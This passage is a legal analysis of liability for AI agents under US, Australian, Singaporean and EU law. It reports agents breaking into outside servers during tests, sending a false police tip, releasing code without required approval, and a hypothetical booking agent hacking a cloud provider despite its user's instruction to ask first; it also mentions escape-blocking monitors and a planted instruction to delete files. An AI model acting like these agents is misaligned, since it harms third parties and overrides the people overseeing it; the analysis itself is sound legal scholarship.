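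The judges stressed that they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents. They also stressed that Perplexity might still be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, including tort, the law of compensation for wrongs. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's piece, comments that a software company that does more to help its users could at some unclear point become the one that gains access.

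Perplexity won because someone else was using its tool. OpenAI and Anthropic were using their own tools, on systems that they or their contractor ran, so the same reasoning suggests that the access should be attributed to them. The ruling protects a developer whose customers deploy its agent, but leaves a company that deploys its own agent with a weaker defense.

It also creates a problem for ordinary deployers. Suppose the housing association sends its agent to order radiators through a supplier's customer portal after the supplier has written to say that it doesn't allow agents there. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the association is accessing the portal, and it is plainly doing so on purpose. Intent would therefore be easier to prove against the association than against OpenAI for an attack on 41 servers. The association might still have a good defence, since breaching a website's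 terms often doesn't violate the CFAA.

### An intrusion that nobody intended

In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the access offence, so that prosecutors would focus on people who clearly meant to get into somebody else's files rather than those who strayed into them. The best-known case about a program that went further than its author wanted is *United States v. Morris*. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had planned and crashed machines around the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the access, and the prosecution did not have to prove he intended the damage.

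*Morris* doesn't settle the Hugging Face case, because Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI told its agents to break into practice targets, which it was entitled to do, inside an environment it believed was closed. It didn't plan any unauthorised access to anyone's computer. The Medicare case is even less like *Morris*, because the agent's task was to look up statistics.

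OpenAI has published extracts from the agents' reasoning. In one, an agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the intended scope. Other agents called the attack unethical and declined to take part. If an employee had written that first note and carried on, American prosecutors would have had strong evidence against OpenAI, because a company can be guilty of a crime that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. But an agent is not an employee, and if it is only a tool, its reasoning is not anyone's state of mind. The responsibility gap that Matthias described is real for criminal law here, because there is a written record of something very like knowing wrongdoing and no person to whom a court can attribute it.

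Even a court that treated agents as people would reach different results in different cases. A human tester whose employer had assured him that everything on the network was fake would have a good defence, and Claude was in that position in most of Anthropic's incidents. The tester would lose that defence if he realised the target was real and carried on, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in all four of its runs against one company.

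A prosecutor would struggle to prove intent from what OpenAI's employees knew. By 27 June some of them knew that agents were moving through the company's network by a route nobody had approved. That is a good reason to stop a test, but knowing that an agent is misbehaving in your own systems falls well short of intending it to enter someone else's. A company that deliberately avoids learning the truth can count as knowing it, but the courts require more than carelessness, and failing to switch on a monitor looks like carelessness. This gives developers a slightly perverse incentive not to read their agents' reasoning, because doing so may give them the knowledge that a prosecutor needs to show.

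At a panel in Washington in October (Keith 2026, *Panel*), experts warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer just because its agent had done something unlawful, and noted that some statutes require only recklessness. The CFAA has an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it applies only to someone who first gained access intentionally. Victims who sue for compensation under the act face the same obstacle, so they would usually do better to claim negligence, which does not require intent.

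Australian law may be somewhat better suited to the Medicare breach. The usual offence there also requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, but Australia's Criminal Code allows a court to attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. But the rule is meant for companies that tolerate lawbreaking by people, and the prosecutor would have to persuade a court that rewarding a model by mistake counts as corporate culture.

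A charge over the false tip would fail on the same element. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. The message fits that description almost exactly, but nobody at Anthropic knew Claude had sent it.

### What regulators and victims did

Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI. The two companies had worked together on the investigation, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. That may well be sensible for both companies, but it means no court will rule on the claim of the victim with the best case. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the incident, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The CFAA would be little use to an outside group, since only those who have suffered damage or loss can sue under it.

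Public authorities can investigate without a victim's cooperation. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and later that month demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The incidents also led to a bill in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act.

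The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anybody intended a break-in. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," the former FTC official Aaron Rieke told the Washington panel. But a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, and the known victims were mostly companies and government agencies. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. The FTC may find deception easier to prove if either firm's internal practice fell short of the safeguards it described to customers. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first breach of this general prohibition, but it can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for years, with fines for violations.

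An Australian taskforce is examining whether OpenAI committed an offence and whether the law is adequate, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The government is considering a duty to report security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a duty.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover these tests, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before a company puts them on the market. The argument is serious because the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be put on the market.

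The argument for the research exemption is much weaker for some of the other incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months when it wrote to the Philadelphia police. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI can say that it meant the ExploitGym test to stay inside a closed environment, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one, but Anthropic cannot say that about an exercise in which it sent a model to randomly chosen live websites. The act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development as well as their sale. The duty to address development risks would mean very little if the research exemption covered everything that happens before a launch.

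Timing is a separate problem for the Commission, because its power to fine the developers of such models began on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. It would have a stronger case over conduct that continued past that date, such as late reporting or weak safeguards left unrepaired.

### Does each disclosure make the next breach more foreseeable?

*Law at the Speed of AI* argued that deployers now know, or ought to know, that agents exceed their instructions. The dates of these incidents weaken that claim against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Medicare breach, the Hugging Face breach and the false tip all happened before OpenAI's first disclosure on 21 July, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests two days after that disclosure, so neither firm ignored a published warning from the other. But what OpenAI had seen for itself since late May does count against it. The public learned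 of this only in August.

A negligence claim over a breach in 2027 would be much stronger, at least against a developer that tests powerful models without their usual safeguards. The developer will find it hard to say that it didn't expect the models to try to escape, and it will have to explain why it lacked precautions that others had adopted. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic has built that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a human. American courts generally won't let a plaintiff use a safety measure adopted after an accident to prove negligence in that accident, but these measures will already exist when the next accident happens.

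An ordinary deployer can learn less from the disclosures. Most of the breaches involved models working on hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A housing association could fairly say that it couldn't predict from this what its repairs agent would do. The Philadelphia tip and the Medicare breach are better evidence against that claim because the agents were doing mundane tasks, although the Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards.

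More disclosures also won't mean that a company intends the break-ins it can foresee. In Anthropic's first review, six runs out of 141,006 reached real organisations, or about one in 23,500. The risk in any single run was tiny, but a company that repeated the whole programme under the same conditions could be almost certain that some run would break into something. Tort law sometimes treats a person who is practically certain of a result as intending it, but courts are reluctant to apply this to statistical certainties about unknown victims. A builder who puts up enough skyscrapers knows that some worker will probably die, but nobody says that he killed the worker on purpose. Criminal courts will probably be at least as cautious when they apply the CFAA.

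If every published report makes the next lawsuit easier to win, a company's lawyers will advise it to publish less. The Medicare breach and the false tip would probably have remained unknown if the company responsible had not disclosed them. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Legislators who want such disclosures to continue could require them, as Australia is considering, so that a company no longer gains a legal advantage over its competitors by saying nothing.

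## Singapore's booking agent and the limits of negligence law

A company that sues for negligence after an agent breaks into its servers must show that a particular person or firm was careless, but not that anyone intended the break-in. Carelessness by a particular party gets harder to show as the chain of firms behind the agent gets longer. A working group of Singapore lawyers examined an invented case of this kind in IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

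Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a web browser. Its terms forbid illegal uses and warn that the agent may take unexpected actions, for which the user remains responsible. Alice, a customer, keeps her name, phone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud company, Z, and gives the agent a link to it. With every task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight.

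At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get it. The hack keeps Z offline for longer and exposes documents that Z stores for other people, some of whom lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent describes the break-in as a high-impact action that it would normally raise with Alice, but notes that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

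### Who owes Z a duty of care?

To win in negligence, Z must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. Under Singapore's leading case, *Spandeck* (2007), a duty requires foreseeable damage and a sufficiently close and direct relationship, which lawyers call proximity. Courts then consider whether policy reasons weigh against a duty.

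The group agreed that each firm in the chain could foresee that its carelessness might harm Z and others. It was much less sure about proximity, because a duty to Z could amount to a duty to the whole world. One reply is that software companies sell at scale, and people already expect them to fix security holes for the benefit of strangers. Similarly, a driver owes a duty to every other road user without knowing them.

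But drivers injure people, while all the losses in this case are financial. English courts seldom award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Singapore's courts apply the *Spandeck* test to every kind of loss, which gives Z a better chance, but they too look for that sort of relationship. Z never relied on Y or the model developer for anything. The group did not discuss this problem, which may be the biggest obstacle to Z's claim.

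### The model developer

The developer has more influence than anyone else over whether a model will break into systems when it gets stuck. IMDA's group suggested that reasonable care could include training the model to follow instructions, building in safeguards against illegal acts, and telling customers about known weaknesses. The case for breach is strongest if the developer's own tests produced break-ins and it sold the model without a warning. If careful tests found nothing, the developer has a decent argument against breach, because the law requires only reasonable care and nobody yet knows how to train a model that never misbehaves.

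Proximity is the weakest point in Z's claim against the developer, which has never heard of Z and may not know that Y sells a booking assistant. Warning customers that the model tends to get round obstacles would help the developer as well as the customers, because once Y knows about this tendency, the failure to guard against it looks more like Y's fault.

### The agent builder

Y is probably the best defendant. It gave the model a browser, wrote its standing instructions and decided what happens when a user doesn't answer. Alice's request to be consulted was only a sentence in a prompt, and Y could have built software to enforce it. The group had also heard of a real coding agent that needed approval from a head of engineering. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release its fix without him. A builder that knows of such cases should plan for the user being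 asleep when the agent needs an answer.

Causation is harder to prove than breach. Software can easily hold a purchase until the user approves it, because payment is a distinct step. But a break-in through a browser may be a long series of clicks and keystrokes that Y's software would have to recognise as an attack. A list of permitted websites might not help, since Z's site would be on it. Z should therefore argue for a simpler precaution, that Y's software should have made the agent wait when the document was unavailable. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning might also have caught the words "high-impact".

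Y will point to its disclaimer. That may count against Alice, subject to Singapore's limits on unfair contract terms, but Z and the identity theft victims never agreed to it. The group thought a disclaimer might still narrow Y's duty of care, though it is hard to see why it should for people who never saw it. The disclaimer also helps to prove that Y knew its agent could do unexpected things.

The firm that supplied the browser tool faces less risk of liability, because the tool worked properly and followed the model's click commands.

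### Alice

Alice is the deployer because the agent works for her own purposes, though the group preferred to call her the user. Proximity may be easier to establish against her than against the developer, because she uses Z's service and sent the agent there. If she has an account with Z, Z may be able to sue her under its terms of service without proving she was careless.

The negligence claim against her is weakest on breach. The group proposed judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had told the agent to ask permission every time and given it an example. The group also doubted that users should bear the heavy burden of constantly watching a general-purpose agent.

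Expectations of users may be rising, however. On 6 November 2026, three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, advised consumers not to rely solely on chat instructions to limit an agent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*. They recommended setting permissions in apps, advised against sharing card details, and warned that users may be liable for what their agents do. Alice ignored two of these precautions, but a claimant would have to show that following them would have prevented the break-in. Even if she had left out her card details, the document would still have contained the name and phone number the agent was looking for.

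### The server operator

The people whose data leaked will probably think of suing Z first, because they know it. They can easily show that Z owed them a duty, since it was storing their documents. Breach is harder to show, because Z had industry-standard security in the group's scenario. The group asked whether such companies must now guard specifically against agents, for instance by using tests to distinguish people from software. Such a test on the login page may do little against an agent that gets in another way. But what counts as standard security will change as agents become common, and if Z falls behind, a court could also reduce the damages Z itself receives.

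Z can recover only for the additional downtime. If maintenance was due to end at 4 a.m. and the hack kept the service offline until noon, Z can claim for eight hours. The identity theft victims have to show that the thieves used data from this leak and not from an earlier one. Defendants will also argue that the thieves caused the loss, but that argument should fail because identity theft is one of the main reasons to protect personal data.

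### Was the break-in foreseeable?

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is the classic example of the rule that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

One view in IMDA's group was that this rule covers many unexpected actions by agents. A company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will cause someone to lose money. The group found Alice's case harder, because hacking a server is arguably out of all proportion to running errands. Some members replied that the hacking was foreseeable because everyone knows agents do unforeseen things. That argument is too broad, since it would make every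 possible loss foreseeable. A better test is whether Y could foresee that an agent which handles personal data and works around obstacles might expose other people's data, and Y probably could.

*Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a July 2026 column in The Business Times, says nobody could have predicted the hack. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, which made such hacks easier to foresee, so Y would have a much better defence for a booking in May 2026 than for one in 2027.

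### What the agent's log proves

The agent's written reasoning is very helpful to Alice because it suggests that the agent was aware of her instruction and disregarded it, so a better prompt would probably have made no difference. It also hurts Y, because it suggests that the model's own judgement was the only safeguard against the break-in.

Both inferences depend on whether the reasoning reflects what drove the agent, and IMDA's group warned that it may leave out steps. The record of tool calls is better evidence because it shows what the agent opened and typed, and whether it ever tried to contact Alice. As with the housing applications, an expert could also rerun the task. They could run it in a closed copy of the system, 50 times with Alice's wording and 50 times with stricter wording. If the agent broke in equally often with both, her prompt would be an unlikely cause. But if it breaks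 in only once in several thousand runs, 100 runs will probably not include a break-in.

Y and the developer hold most of this evidence, while the identity theft victims hold almost none. The group therefore suggested studying record-keeping duties, and presumptions that would make claims easier to prove.

Even a reliable log would not show that any person knew about the break-in. Singapore's closest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a glitch led trading software to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The dissenting judge asked whether a reasonable trader would have seen the price as a mistake. Under the majority's approach, the agent's reasoning would not be evidence of what Y knew. But the software in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, so it is an open question whether the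 same approach applies to agents.

### If no one was careless

The group accepted that the break-in might still happen even if the developer tested its model properly, Y built in sensible limits, and Alice did what she could. Z would then lose in negligence against all three. Its remaining option would be vicarious liability, which the group did not discuss.

To establish vicarious liability, Z must show that the wrongdoer was an employee or in a similar position, and that the wrong was closely enough connected to the work.

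Courts now supplement the traditional control test by asking whether a worker is part of the defendant's business or runs their own, because employers can't always direct how skilled work is done. A hospital, for example, can't tell a surgeon exactly where to cut. In *Ng Huat Seng v Munib Mohammad Madni* (2017), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to make homeowners vicariously liable for a demolition contractor that ran its own business. An AI agent has no business of its own, so if the housing association uses one every day to order repairs, the agent resembles an employee much more than a contractor.

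Alice's position is different, because Y supplies her agent and keeps most of the control over how it works. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm, under a contract that said the driver was the firm's servant. When the driver injured somebody, the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable, because the firm could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane. Alice can tell her agent which class to book, but she has little say in how the model pursues the booking. On this analogy, Y would be liable, and the term making users responsible would not protect it against Z.

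### Doing the job badly, or not doing it at all

An employer is liable if an employee does the job badly, but generally not if he is pursuing his own ends. The employer can be liable even for conduct it has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver caused an accident by obstructing a rival bus, which the company had told its drivers not to do. The company was liable because he was trying to win passengers for it. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company.

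Alice's agent is more like the bus driver. It broke into a server against instructions, but did so to get the details it needed for her booking. The comparison is imperfect because the driver was still driving a bus while obstructing a rival, whereas breaking into a server is hardly a way of booking a class. A secretary who burgled an office to find a phone number for her boss would be a borderline case. Still, a company that gives an agent a browser and tells it to get things done has created much of the risk, which is a good reason to hold the company liable.

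The test works less well when an agent's conduct serves no task. IMDA's group mentions an agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. An employee who did this for his own profit would clearly be engaged in private business. An agent has no private business, so treating its conduct as such could leave the victim with nobody to sue, as with employee excess in German data protection law.

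### Can software commit a wrong?

The remaining objection is that vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone other than the party held liable. An AI agent owes Z no duty and so cannot breach one, which means there may be no liability to pass on to Y.

One reply is that an employer can be liable even if the victim cannot sue the wrongdoer. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a woman was injured at work because her husband, who worked for the same employer, was careless. The law at the time barred her from suing him, but the English Court of Appeal held the employer liable. The case only partly helps, because the husband was still a person who had failed to take care.

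A better reply is to attribute the agent's acts to the company and then ask whether those acts were careless. Negligence law compares conduct with that of a reasonable person and does not require a guilty mind, so the court would not have to find one in the software. If an employee of Y had broken into Z's servers to book a class, that would clearly fall short of reasonable care.

This would extend the law by making Y pay even though no human had done anything wrong. Y would pay only if a person who did the same thing would have been at fault, so the rule is narrower than liability for everything an agent does. The comparison with a person is easy for a break-in but much harder for work that no person does in a similar way, such as adjusting thousands of prices every minute. Judges may well prefer to leave this change to parliament.

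### What the working group left open

The group made no policy recommendations. Most members thought the common law could handle many cases, though they expected claimants to struggle with cost and proof. The group left three questions for further study: how to divide responsibilities along the chain, how to help consumers with little bargaining power, and who should bear a loss that no one could foresee.

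The group also considered strict liability for the developer, the agent builder and the deployer, possibly with one of them paying the victim first and then seeking contributions from the others. Some members feared that this would treat careful and careless firms the same. The Business Times column exaggerates when it argues that the incentive to test would disappear, because testing would still save money. If a careful firm's agents cause two break-ins a year and a careless firm's cause 40, the careless firm pays for 38 more.

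The worry about open-ended liability is more serious, because a single leak can harm many people. As a compromise, the group discussed capping liability or limiting it to victims within one or two steps of the agent. The group included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta but nobody from a consumer organisation, which may have affected how much weight it gave these worries.

The government has not settled who is liable either. In January 2026 the minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's mistakes, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that another minister, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament in November that the government was working on safeguards and standards.

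### What Singapore asks of deployers

For now, deployers have IMDA's framework for agentic AI, which makes organisations accountable for what their agents do but carries no penalties. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and no wider permissions than the person who authorises it. It also recommends keeping logs that nobody can delete, and tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond.

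One of its examples is Dayos, a software company that sorts its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Sorting requests this way is easier for an IT department than for the maker of a personal assistant, who cannot list in advance everything customers will ask for.

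IMDA also advises organisations to block an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. Although the framework is voluntary, a court could treat this advice as evidence of what a reasonable builder would do, which would strengthen Z's claim that Y was careless. If Y had followed the advice and its software had recognised that the next step needed approval, the agent would have stopped while Alice was asleep. She might have missed the class and been disappointed with Y.

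## The European Union's product liability rules and the directive it withdrew

Alice's case depended on who had been careless. Under a European Union rule that applies from 9 December 2026, however, a company that makes a defective AI agent must compensate people for certain kinds of damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. The rule seldom applies to deployers, and it does not cover victims who have only lost money. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would have made it easier to sue deployers for negligence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

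### Software becomes a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. Software now counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that software.

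The new rules cover products that reach the market, or that a company first puts to use, after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the old directive covers products from before that date, so neither would have applied to an agent launched on the 9th. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

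The old and new rules will run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). It will sometimes be hard to tell which rules apply to an AI agent, because its makers keep changing it. Under the new directive's preamble, an update or the system's own learning can change a product so much that it counts as a new one. A builder that launched an email assistant in October 2026 and gives it the ability to delete customers' files in 2027 has probably launched a new product. Routine updates don't have that effect.

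### An agent deletes a customer's photos

Suppose a computer repair shop uses an AI agent to free up space on customers' laptops. A French agent builder sells the agent under its own brand, and the agent runs on another company's language model. The shop tells the agent to delete temporary files. On one laptop it also deletes a folder of 9,000 family photos and the accounts of the customer's translation business. The customer has no backup. A recovery firm charges her €1,200 and saves most of the photos but none of the accounts. Rebuilding the accounts costs her €1,600 in lost work.

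She can claim from the agent builder if she proves that the agent was defective, she suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product, which other products it will work with, and any ability it has to keep learning after launch.

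In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for his Mars vehicle's accident because nobody could have predicted it. The directive can still hold the manufacturer liable because it only determines who pays, not who is to blame.

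An agent can make a mistake without being defective, however. The builder might show that its agent deletes the wrong files once in 50,000 jobs and that human technicians do so more often. The customer can answer that the public expects a clean-up tool to leave family photos alone, and that the builder could have made such mistakes harmless by keeping deleted files for 30 days. Her argument seems stronger, because the precaution is cheap and an agent's mistakes are inevitable. She would need to show more than that a competitor sells a safer agent, though, because under the directive a better product on the market does not by itself make this one defective.

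A warning that the agent may take unexpected actions would not protect the builder from liability. Under the preamble, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong, and Article 15 bars it from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. Company Y's disclaimer in the Singapore case would offer very little protection against such a claim.

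The builder also owes the full amount if somebody else contributed to the damage. If a file on the laptop contained a criminal's hidden instruction to delete the photos, and the agent was defective because it obeyed such instructions, the builder could not deduct the criminal's share. It also could not deduct the shop's share if the shop had been careless. Only negligence by the customer or somebody she is responsible for can reduce her compensation, so the builder would argue that she should have kept a backup.

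### Defects that arrive with an update

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company.

Most agent builders can do that for years. Suppose an agent worked well until March, when its builder switched to a newer language model that was more persistent in finishing its tasks. The builder would be liable for the resulting defect, and the model developer could be too if its model was a defective component. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) summarises the German government's reasoning for tying liability to this sort of control, which is that a manufacturer who has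 it can still prevent defects after the product has left production.

The builder has another defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the builder itself knew. The defence looks weak for a mistake that happens once in 50,000 jobs, because a few hundred thousand test runs would probably have revealed it, and a defect counts as discoverable regardless of the cost of finding it. The defence may be more useful when the harmful behaviour emerges only after the agent interacts with other companies' agents, which the builder could not have included in its tests.

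### Proving that the agent was defective

The customer knows that her photos are gone but not how the agent works. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and reports of similar deletions. The court can also require the builder, within reason, to present this evidence in a form she can understand. If the builder doesn't comply, the court must presume that the agent was defective.

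The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes photos when told to delete temporary files looks similar, but the builder might reply that the photos were in a folder called "temp". If she proves the defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

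A broader presumption applies in technically complex cases. If a claimant would still face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link after the builder's disclosure, she has to show only that it is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity and adds that she need not explain how the system works to show that she faces these difficulties. The builder can rebut all of these presumptions.

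The shop may have the best evidence, because it wrote the agent's instructions, set its permissions and perhaps kept its log. But the directive only requires the parties to a lawsuit to disclose evidence, and the shop may not be a party. Under Germany's new Product Liability Act, courts can also order third parties to disclose evidence, including suppliers, software firms and the authorities that monitor product safety, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A third party that refuses may face penalties, but its refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective. That is fair to the builder, because it can't force the shop to cooperate.

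According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner had doubted at a hearing in April whether Germany was allowed to add such a rule. The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or milder than its own. However, its preamble lists disclosure by third parties among the matters the directive does not regulate, so Germany was probably free to add the rule.

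### Lost photos count, but lost money does not

The directive lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, property used exclusively for professional purposes, or data used for professional purposes.

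The customer can therefore recover the €1,200 she paid to rescue the photos, but not the €1,600 she lost because of the accounts. The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. If the agent had overheated and ruined her laptop, she could claim for it even though she also used it for work. She could not claim for the loss of a spreadsheet that she used for both her household and her business. If she had a free backup of the photos, she would have no material loss to claim. Compensation for the sentimental value of the photos that nobody could save depends on national law, and German law generally gives none.

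The directive does not cover pure financial loss, meaning loss of money that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. If the agent had used a card saved on the laptop to buy €300 of online storage, the builder would owe her nothing for that under the directive. But if the agent causes damage that the directive does cover, she can claim for all the material losses that follow from it. If the agent had deleted the only key to a digital wallet holding her savings of €20,000, she could probably claim the €20,000. It is hard to see why she should be compensated when an agent destroys the key to her money but not when it spends the money.

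| Loss | Claim against the agent builder under the directive | Claim against the shop under national law |
|---|---|---|
| €1,200 to recover family photos | Yes, if the agent was defective | Yes, if the shop was at fault |
| €1,600 of work lost with the business accounts | No, because she used the data professionally | Probably, under her contract with the shop |
| €300 spent with her saved card | No, because it is pure financial loss | Probably, under her contract with the shop |
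| The shop's lost customers | No, because it is a business loss | None; the shop would need a contract claim against the builder |

Most of the claims described so far would fail because the directive does not cover the kind of damage involved. The unwanted boiler caused the housing association a financial loss as a business. The tenant whose medical details reached the plumber suffered a breach of privacy. The preamble expressly excludes privacy breaches and discrimination, so she would have to seek compensation under the GDPR. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company. The identity theft victims in Singapore lost money through a data leak, which the directive distinguishes from the destruction of data.

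### Why the shop usually falls outside the directive

Article 8 makes the manufacturers of the product and of any defective component liable. If either is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too. A warehousing and shipping firm may be liable if there is no importer or representative, and a distributor may be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. The customer could claim from the builder and, if the model was defective, from the model developer. Each would owe her the full amount, and the one that paid could seek a contribution from the other. Article 8 doesn't cover the shop, which only used the agent.

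However, a deployer can become a manufacturer by putting its own name on the agent as if it had made it, or by developing an agent for its own use, which Article 4(10) expressly includes. The second condition could cover many more deployers than lawmakers perhaps expected, because anyone can now assemble an agent from a language model, some instructions and a few tools. A shop that types instructions into a finished product has hardly developed software, but it probably has if its technician writes a program that connects a language model to customers' hard drives, even if the program took only an afternoon to write.

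The shop would also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it to use. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and either creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on one's own data could qualify.

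Ordinary settings will rarely meet that test, so a builder can't shift liability to deployers simply by giving them more to adjust. If the builder offers a switch that lets the agent delete files without asking, it should have foreseen that some customers would use it. The builder of a general-purpose agent has foreseen, or should have foreseen, many purposes. If the builder authorises customers to retrain the agent, the change stays within the builder's control, so the builder remains the manufacturer and the customer does not become one.

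The customer can still sue the shop under national law, which the directive does not affect. In Germany, she would have a contract claim, and the shop would have to show that it was not at fault for the breach. That may well be her easiest claim, and it could cover the lost work too. If the agent had reached through the customer's network and deleted a neighbour's files, the neighbour would have no contract with the shop. He would have to prove that the shop was careless, or sue the builder.

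### How far the member states have got

A directive takes effect through national law. All 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still reported no significant progress in France or Spain. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

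The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company before it becomes national law. A customer in Dublin might have to rely on existing Irish law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also have a claim against the state for the delay, but few people would bring one over €1,200.

National laws will also differ slightly. Finland excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Hungary limits it for medicines. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" before "difficulties", which makes the presumption for complex cases easier to trigger. The directive does not expressly allow this change, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

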